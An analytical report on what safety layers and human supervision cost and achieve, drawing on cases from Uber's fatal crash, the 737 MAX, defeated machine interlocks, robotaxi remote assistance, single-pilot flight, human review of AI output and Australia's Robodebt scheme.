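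Each of these decisions relied on another safeguard. Delaying braking for a second was safer if the operator was watching the road, and having only one operator was safer if someone checked that she was watching. Reviewing each decision separately could have missed how much the risk grew when Uber combined them.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. It said Uber disabled Volvo's braking because of technical complexities, and did not describe this as a way to save money. Disabling the system broke no federal safety standard, because none required automatic emergency braking at the time.

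#### What Uber changed

Uber later solved both technical problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. Volvo's warning and braking stayed on when Uber resumed testing in December 2018. The engineers also phased out the one-second suppression, let the car brake hard to soften a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

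These repairs show that the conflict with Volvo's system could be solved, but doing so took engineers' time, which costs money. A technical reason for leaving out a safety layer can therefore overlap with a financial one. This is an inference, not an NTSB finding.

Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it stopped suppressing the brakes, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The Tempe cars had gone up to 45. With the same braking force, a car at 25 stops in less than a third of the distance it would need at 45, so the software has more time to check a hazard before it must brake. The result is encouraging for slow driving on a familiar route, but it does not show whether the old system could have braked freely at 45 without more false alarms.

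### The Boeing 737 MAX

A false stop in a warehouse wastes a minute or so, but some machines, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop safely. In an aircraft, an automatic correction at the wrong time can be more dangerous than none.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that bad data from a single sensor on each plane led MCAS to force a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight into repeated dives. The planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

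MCAS was therefore using the single-sensor rule for an action that could cause a crash. With the invented forklift figures, requiring both sensors to agree would reduce false activations from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent and roughly double missed activations. That would be a bad trade for a forklift that might run somebody over, but it makes sense when a false activation can bring down an aircraft. A disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault, though not which sensor is right, and the software can then leave the controls to the pilots. According to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, Boeing redesigned MCAS after the second crash to use both sensors and to push less strongly.

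Like Uber, Boeing relied on people to correct the system's mistakes. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing assumed pilots could respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, although its own test pilots took more than ten in simulators. Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* notes that Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew manuals, which put airline pilots at a further disadvantage.

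The clearest commercial motive was to limit pilot training. If pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX after a computer course, airlines would not have to pay for simulator sessions or take pilots off flights to attend them, so the aircraft would be cheaper to adopt and easier to sell. Sam Chui's *Boeing 737 MAX Fraud* (2024), summarising the Justice Department's case, says stricter training would have meant losses for both Boeing and its customers. Boeing tried to persuade regulators not to require simulators and reversed its position only in January 2020, after both crashes.

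The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the computer course. In its agreement with Boeing, the Department of Justice says the company obtained this decision by fraud, because the FAA had "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. Their report, quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), refers to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

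This doesn't prove that Boeing used one sensor to save money. The aircraft already had a second sensor, so using it would have added engineering work but no new sensor. There is much stronger evidence that Boeing avoided simulator training to save money. That training might have helped pilots recover when the sensor failed.

### Interlocks that workers defeat

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking across a whole fleet, whereas factory workers often disable safety devices one machine at a time. An interlocked guard, for example, has a switch that detects whether its door is closed. A worker can defeat the switch by inserting a spare copy of the part normally attached to the door, which lets the machine run with the door open.

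*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) was the first large German study of the problem. The team, which included researchers from the country's statutory accident insurers, surveyed about 1,000 safety experts on how common defeating was and examined about 200 cases in detail. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, reports the study's main estimate that protective devices were defeated, temporarily or permanently, on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines. Most of the machines in the recorded cases were recent models carrying the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. In some cases the supplier had explained how to tamper with the machine and provided the tools.

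Other accounts describe the 37 per cent differently. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German body that represents safety interests in standard-setting, applies the figure to protective devices rather than machines. The difference could be large. If every machine had four devices and workers defeated 11 per cent of all devices at random, about 37 per cent of machines would have at least one defeated device.

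DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey by the insurers, in which 839 people took part between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2 per cent, with 17.2 per cent defeated temporarily for particular tasks and 10 per cent permanently. A permanent defeat is especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about it.

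About 45 per cent of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32 per cent for fixed guards and 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam and get in the way less. Respondents most often linked defeating to troubleshooting and clearing faults (63 per cent), followed by setting up (52 per cent) and repairs (51 per cent). During this work, people need to reach into the machine or see its parts moving. The injury study that Nix, the machine-safety consultant, cited in 2014 found a similar pattern.

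Managers often know. In 50.7 per cent of answers, a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9 per cent of respondents could rule it out. The survey compares companies where superiors tolerated defeating, at least in some circumstances, with companies where they did not:

| | Tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
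| Accident rate given by the survey | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes the gap as evidence that managers have a huge influence on safety. They probably do have some influence, but company size may explain part of the gap. In small firms, 59.1 per cent of respondents said a manager had known that safeguards were being defeated, compared with 45 per cent in large ones. Small firms also had a larger share of machines with defeated safeguards (37.1 per cent against 23.1). Machines that are awkward to run with the guards on could also make workers more likely to defeat safeguards and managers more likely to tolerate it.

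Workers who defeat interlocks can undo expensive engineering. Suppose an interlock has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, but workers have defeated it on one machine in ten. The average probability that it will not act when needed is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. Buying interlocks that are ten times as reliable would lower this only to about 0.10, while halving the number defeated would lower it to about 0.06. The true probability may be higher if dangerous situations are most common during troubleshooting, when people are also most likely to defeat the interlock.

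### What the surveys can show

Safety experts visit many machines and know what to look for, but they estimated the percentages from experience rather than by counting. According to DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015), the older study aimed only for a rough estimate. Its 940 general questionnaires were collected mainly at the insurers' training centres, which are likely to attract people interested in safety. Supervisors recorded the detailed cases when they found a machine with a defeated safeguard or someone pointed one out. Those cases are good evidence of how and why people defeat safeguards, but they can't show how often it happens, because the researchers did not count the machines whose safeguards were intact.

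The newer survey recruited people at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media advertising. People who have seen many defeated guards may be more likely to respond, but safety officers may miss temporary defeats because workers can restore the guard before an inspection. The survey could therefore overestimate or underestimate how common the practice is. Respondents' estimates of the share of defeated machines varied widely, and some people answered for several companies.

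Respondents reported whether defeating had ever caused an accident or near accident at any company they supervised. The 36.8 per cent is therefore probably the share of respondents who knew of such an event, not a yearly risk to workers. Someone who supervises a large company, or a consultant who supervises many companies, has had more chances to learn of one.

The two surveys differ too much in method and industry to show whether defeating has become more or less common. In the newer survey, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that it had declined over ten years, and the overall estimate of 27.2 per cent is lower than the older survey's 37 per cent. But DGUV describes the older figure as covering metalworking, and the newer survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 per cent. Both surveys suggest that defeating is not rare.

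HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Managers, supervisors and operators all described defeating interlocks as the norm. They linked it to setting up, testing a new program, removing metal shavings and smoothing rough edges. The study was small and qualitative, and HSE warns that its findings may not apply across British engineering, so it is more useful for understanding why people defeat interlocks than for estimating how often they do.

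### Removing the reason to defeat

KANBrief recommends that designers first make the machine easy to use with its safeguards on. They can then make the safeguards harder to defeat, for instance with coded switches that people cannot bypass with a simple spare part, and program the controls to detect implausible signals, such as those showing that a door never opens. Regulators sometimes emphasise making safeguards harder to defeat. *Machine Guarding Factsheet 2026* (2026), from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, tells businesses to make guards as difficult as possible to bypass and rules out wing nuts and other fasteners that people can undo by hand.

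An interlock that is harder to defeat does not help a technician who has to watch a moving part to find a fault. KANBrief says that many machines have no safe mode for setup or troubleshooting, so workers cannot do those jobs without defeating a safeguard. Even on machines that have one, workers may defeat the guard because it blocks their view or slows them down.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers are therefore expected to consider why someone might want to defeat an interlock and to reduce the incentive to do so. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a way to do this for machines already in use. A team lists each task on a machine, including cleaning and clearing jams, with the operating mode and the safeguard in place. It then goes through 72 possible incentives to bypass the safeguard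 and marks whether each has a slight or significant effect. Each task is then rated as having a low, moderate, significant or high probability of bypassing. The company deals first with machines that have at least one task rated high.

Safety staff at four companies tried the tool. Of the 46 combinations of task and safeguard in the results, seven were rated high, 13 significant, 24 moderate and two low. The high ratings included adjusting a conveyor's speed, programming a robot and clearing a jam. The list of incentives includes guards that trip for no reason, but none of the companies marked this for any task. They commonly answered that bypassing made the work easier and that people had to remove the safeguard to do the job. False stops may still lead people to defeat safeguards elsewhere, but reducing them would not have solved the main problems at these four companies.

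The ratings depend on the judgement of whoever fills in the form. Safety staff do not operate the machines, so the researchers recommend involving operators. The companies also volunteered, and the ratings were predictions rather than records of how often workers bypassed each safeguard.

DGUV says the best time to deal with the problem is before buying the machine. In its newer survey, only 56.3 per cent of respondents said their companies considered, when buying machinery, whether staff might defeat the safeguards. Among small firms the figure was 34 per cent. Part of the reason may be how firms calculate the benefit. Suppose the packing robot from the start of this report jams ten times a shift. Opening the interlocked gate and restarting adds a minute and a half each time, or 55 hours over a year of 220 shifts. A slow-speed mode that lets staff clear jams safely costs $6,000 and saves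 two-thirds of that time. If staff time costs $60 an hour, the mode saves $2,200 a year and pays for itself in 2.7 years.

That calculation assumes that staff currently use the gate. If they have already defeated the interlock, they are saving all 55 hours, and the safe mode would slow them down. It would then cost $6,000 plus $1,100 a year in lost time, and its only benefit would be fewer injuries.

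## People who supervise vehicles and aircraft

A second sensor is mostly a one-off purchase, but a person who watches a vehicle earns a wage for every hour it runs. The cost of that person for each mile driven is:

Cost per mile = hourly cost ÷ (vehicles per person × miles per hour)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor costs $30 an hour and a robotaxi averages 15 miles an hour.

| Arrangement | Cost per mile |
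|---|---|
| Two people in each car | $4.00 |
| One person in each car | $2.00 |
| One remote person for 20 cars | $0.10 |
| One remote person for 40 cars | $0.05 |

Taking the last person out of the car saves $1.90 a mile. Doubling the number of cars per remote worker after that saves only five cents more, but for a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, five cents a mile comes to about $10 million a year.

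A robotaxi with a monitor on board costs about as much in wages as an ordinary taxi and has more expensive equipment, so removing the monitor is an obvious way to save money. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that the driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. She also describes a 2024 cost model in which labour remained a significant expense for robotaxis even without a driver. In that model, the service's ability to compete depended most on how far each car drove and how much of its time it spent on paid work.

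### What remote staff can do

Unlike a monitor in the car, most remote staff cannot see a hazard and brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer questions a car sends them, such as how to get round an obstacle, and the car can reject their advice.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla, by contrast, told Markey in a letter that its staff could drive a car remotely as a last resort, for instance to move one stuck in a bad position.

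| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but a few can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo says they have done only in training | 9 hours |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Aurora | No | 12 hours |

The ten cents a mile therefore pays for a different safety layer from the one that costs $2. The monitor in the car provides human supervision. A remote adviser provides something closer to human review, and only when the software detects that it needs help. Waymo told Markey that answers take seconds on average and that these requests are not designed for avoiding collisions. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the imminent collision with the pedestrian only 1.2 seconds beforehand, too late for anyone to answer a request for help.

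Remote staff can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but none would tell the senator how often remote staff intervene.

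### Tesla and Aurora

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. That December it began testing cars without monitors, and it then offered rides in them to customers. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported claims that the monitors were now following in separate cars, though nobody had officially confirmed what those cars were for. A person in a chase car costs at least as much as a person in the robotaxi, so the arrangement would make financial sense only as a temporary step.

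Tesla was slow at first to run its Austin robotaxis unsupervised. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cites Robotaxi Tracker, a website independent of Tesla. By about March 2026, the site had counted 37 Tesla robotaxis in Austin, of which no more than eight had ever run unsupervised, and four of those eight had not appeared for 30 days. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

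Jalopnik also repeats a claim that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing four times as often as human drivers. Such comparisons are difficult because robotaxi companies have to report minor crashes, which people often don't. Most of the cars still had monitors at the time, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of removing them. If the figure was roughly right, though, Tesla had reason to fix the system before removing any monitors.

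Aurora, by contrast, launched driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with an observer riding in the back on some trips, then increased supervision. Less than three weeks after the launch, it moved the observer into the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). PACCAR, which built the trucks, requested the change. Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that the request was because of certain prototype parts in PACCAR's vehicle. He said the company's 2.7 million tests showed the trucks did not need anyone in the driver's seat.

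Accounts differ on the observer's role. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) said the person would be able to intervene if needed. The difference matters because someone who never touches the controls adds little protection.

PACCAR may have made the request partly because a crash could damage its name and bring lawsuits, while the trucking service keeps the savings on wages. This is an inference, as PACCAR's stated concern was the parts. The observer also costs less per mile in a truck than in a robotaxi. An observer paid $30 an hour in a truck traveling 60 miles an hour costs 50 cents a mile.

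### Sharing staff across a fleet

One remote worker can serve many cars because few cars need help at once. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, according to Gizmodo. A session began about every four to five miles. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes the company as saying that it had roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. At those rates, an average agent would have been busy between 30 and 80 per cent of the time. Vogt saw no "huge cost benefit" in reducing the help much further, which is consistent with the small savings at the bottom of the cost table.

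In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Many of those vehicles are parked or charging at any moment. If cars on the road average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 must be driving at a time to cover four million miles a week, or 23 per agent. At $30 an hour, the 70 agents would cost about nine cents a mile. Their actual wages may be lower, since about half work in the Philippines.

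A large pool of agents copes better than the same number working separately. Suppose each car needs help 3 per cent of the time, and the cars' problems are unrelated. If each agent looks after 20 cars, two or more will need help at once about 12 per cent of the time, and at least one will have to wait. If 50 agents instead share 1,000 cars, the ratio is the same, but more than 50 cars will need help at once only about 0.02 per cent of the time. A manager who looked at those waiting times could reasonably conclude that the company had too many agents.

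The calculation no longer holds when one event causes many requests, just as redundant sensors fail together when dust covers them all. If a power cut made 120 of the 1,000 cars request help at once, 70 would have to wait. A car waiting in a junction can also block others, which may then need help too.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to congestion.

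SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported in its summary of a public hearing on the episode that more than 1,500 Waymos had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

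If Waymo had 70 agents on duty that day, as it did two months later, the 1,500 stalled cars amounted to more than 20 per agent, even if the agents ignored every other city. The cars may not all have stalled at the same time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points to a design weakness. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to decide which to free first, and a system that handles each car separately may struggle to do that. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the episode shows that remote assistance needs regulation.

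Self-driving companies usually treat stopping as the safe response when nobody answers. Interiano says an Aurora truck would pull safely off the freeway, so a missed request should not affect its safety. That may well protect the truck and the people near it, but in San Francisco the stopped cars put other people at risk, including whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

Waymo could have kept more agents on standby. In the example, tripling the staff would raise their cost from 10 cents a mile to 30, and the extra agents would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. This limits the number of cars that can get stuck, but the company has to act before most of them need help.

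Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can often manage, but outsiders cannot tell how much protection the checks provided because Waymo has not disclosed how often an agent's answer changes what a car does.

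### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar saving. European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners, and long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so fewer flights would need a third pilot. If a pilot costs a hypothetical $200 an hour, leaving one off a 12-hour flight saves $2,400, or $8 for each of 300 passengers.

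The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two experiments in flight simulators. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety.

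Their first concern was a pilot who falls ill or falls asleep. In an earlier simulation, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are less accurate than a colleague, who can notice sweating or a strange remark and ask about it. Software that checks for illogical commands does not help much during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.

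A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot picked the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned and they worked through it together.

Waking the second pilot doesn't solve these problems immediately, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the experiments, the procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found this hard to obey, and some thought it unrealistic, particularly when the woken pilot was the captain. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

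The study does not show that the proposal would cause more accidents. One experiment found no effect of recent sleep on crew performance, but it involved few pilots. Manufacturers also did not give the researchers details of their planned systems. AIN (2025) reports that EASA said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going further. The agency required evidence of equal safety before removing a pilot, and it kept the second pilot because it lacked that evidence.

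Rutten and colleagues also doubted the saving. They assumed that EASA would not relax its limits on pilots' working hours, in which case two pilots could not take over flights that now need three. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

### Does the supervisor notice?

All of this assumes that a supervisor is paying attention, and paying attention becomes harder as the system improves. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Rare events are hard to spot even when people are fresh. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only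 one in 100 did.

Watching a road is more interesting than watching a dial, but dangerous faults can be much rarer than one in 100. If a car has a dangerous fault every 30,000 miles and averages 15 miles an hour, its monitor will face one about every 2,000 hours, or roughly once per year of full-time work.

Shorter spells of work can help. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse at it. Applying his schedule to human monitors in cars would double the cost to $4 a mile, unless they could do other useful work between spells. Remote staff at Waymo, Tesla and Aurora work far longer shifts, but they answer requests rather than watch for rare events, so tiredness is probably a bigger problem for them than drifting attention.

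According to the companies' letters, Tesla uses software to detect distraction, Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor and lets agents log out when they are tired, and Aurora has staff leave their desks during breaks. The companies give no results showing that these measures keep people alert. A camera can show that someone has looked away, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash, but it may miss someone who is looking at the road without thinking about it. In aircraft, Rutten and colleagues expected visits from cabin crew to reduce boredom and drowsiness, but warned that the crew might notice a problem too late.

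### When removing the supervisor is right

A supervisor who rarely notices anything costs almost as much as a good one. Suppose a dangerous fault that nobody catches leads to an accident with an average total cost of $100,000, counting everyone affected, and a supervisor catches 60 per cent of such faults. At $2 a mile, the supervisor is worth paying for only if the car has a dangerous fault more often than once in 30,000 miles. If boredom cuts the share caught to 30 per cent, faults must occur more often than once in 15,000 miles to justify the expense. A company that does nothing to keep its supervisors alert therefore makes it easier to justify removing them.

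Whether to keep a monitor depends on how many accidents the system has with and without one. Supporters of removal often point out that the system is already safer than a human driver, which is a good reason to let it replace human drivers but not a reason to remove the monitor. Suppose human drivers have ten accidents per million miles, the system alone has four, and the system with a monitor has two. If monitors cost $2 million per million miles, they prevent two accidents for that money, so keeping them is worthwhile if an average accident costs more than $1 million. If monitors caused more accidents than they prevented, for example by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment, removing them would be right even if they cost nothing.

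Waymo has a strong case on this test. At $2 a mile, monitors would have cost about $540 million over its 271.3 million miles. By the company's count, its cars had about three crashes in that distance that killed or seriously injured someone. Even if monitors had prevented all three, the cost would have been about $180 million per crash, many times the $14.2 million that the US government uses as the value of a statistical life. Monitors might also have prevented some of the roughly 183 injury crashes, but they could have done little about the many in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

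Tesla cannot yet make this case, because it has driven too few miles without monitors and has not published detailed safety data on them.

Before a company removes any monitors, it can gather some of the evidence by recording every time a monitor takes over and using a simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Many of these interventions will prove unnecessary, and the rest give an estimate of how many accidents the monitors prevent. The estimate depends on whether the simulation correctly predicts what other drivers and pedestrians would have done.

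## People and software that review AI output

Someone who reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect usually has minutes to respond, while a monitor in a robotaxi may have only a second or two. But the organisation has to pay for the reviewer's time.

### What a review is worth

For a batch of outputs, the calculation is:

Net value = (outputs × error rate × share caught × harm per error) − (outputs × review time × wage)

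In an invented example, an AI system drafts 1,000 letters to customers, and 1 per cent contain a mistake that would cost $500. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each letter and catches 60 per cent of the mistakes. The firm can have the reviewer read every letter or only the 200 that a program ranks as riskiest.

| Letters reviewed | Mistakes among them | Harm avoided | Cost of review | Net value |
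|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | $3,000 | $5,000 | −$2,000 |
| Riskiest 200, if they hold 80% of the mistakes | 8 | $2,400 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| 200, if the ranking is no better than chance | 2 | $600 | $1,000 | −$400 |

Reviewing every letter would break even only if one in 60 contained a mistake. Reviewing 200 is worth the cost as long as those letters contain more than a third of the mistakes.

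A firm could take a long time to discover that its ranking was poor, because nobody reads the other 800 letters. It could check by reviewing a random 40 of them in every batch, at $200 a batch. After 50 batches, the reviewer would have found about three mistakes if the ranking worked, and about 12 if it was no better than chance. The reviews would have cost $10,000, while a working ranking would have gained the firm $70,000.

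The ranking should also account for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one in 10,000 of the low-ranked letters contains a mistake that would cost $100,000. The expected loss from such mistakes across the 800 letters is $8,000, and reviewing them all would avoid $4,800 of that loss at a cost of $4,000. A program that ranked letters only by the chance of a mistake would leave these 800 unreviewed.

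### Letting the AI system choose what to review

One way to rank outputs is to ask the AI system how confident it is in each. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this approach for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts at or above a chosen confidence level would go through automatically, and a clinician would review the rest. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

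Reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

The researchers chose each system's confidence level using half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. An arrangement passed only if they could be 95 per cent confident that its reliability was at least 76 per cent.

Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that GPT-5.4 needed a third more review.

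Neither ranking was as good as the one in the letters example. If both systems were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, the 30 per cent of Sonnet 5's cases sent to review contained a little under 60 per cent of its errors, and the 39 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases sent to review contained about half. The firm in the example would gain about $270 by reviewing 296 letters with a ranking like Sonnet 5's, but would lose more than $400 by reviewing 392 with one like GPT-5.4's. These estimates are rough, because more than a quarter of the clinical verdicts were wrong, and mistakes may be easier or harder to rank when they are rare.

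No clinicians took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, and calculated how far that figure could fall before each arrangement failed. The arrangement with Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right 68 per cent of the time, while the one with GPT-5.4 would need about 81 per cent. Comparing arrangements at a single target can also give erratic results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it passed only by sending every case to a clinician.

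### When output grows faster than review

AI systems also increase the amount of work that needs review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it into the product.

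*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent.

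Because more developers were also active, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied more on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
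| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than these percentages suggest, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those two dates, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

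Even so, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers still merged most pull requests, although the share fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts reflect only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, and fewer people reading the code may notice fewer problems. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents in the running product and code that becomes harder to maintain. Some of this damage could take years to appear.

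Some of the lost review may have been of little use. Even before the change, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. Those reviewers may have read the code carefully or barely looked at it, and the data don't show which. The company's target, merged pull requests, measured the extra output but not the loss of human review.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, removed human checks from a system that made errors far more often. Welfare payments in Australia depend on how much the recipient earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with their tax records, which turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated roughly 20,000 of the most suspicious. An officer would read the file and ask the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the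 officer would require the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department would consider demanding money back only after these checks.

The government proposed a cheaper method in its 2015 budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later examined the scheme. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads the earnings in a person's tax records evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

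An officer who phoned the recipient or the employer could have found the mistake. According to extracts from the inquiry's report, published by the association Self-Employed Australia, the department could now raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. If recipients didn't supply details to contradict the figure, the system would automatically raise a debt, and the department planned to add a 10 per cent penalty. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reported that the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week in late 2016. Its officers had previously investigated about that many cases in a year.

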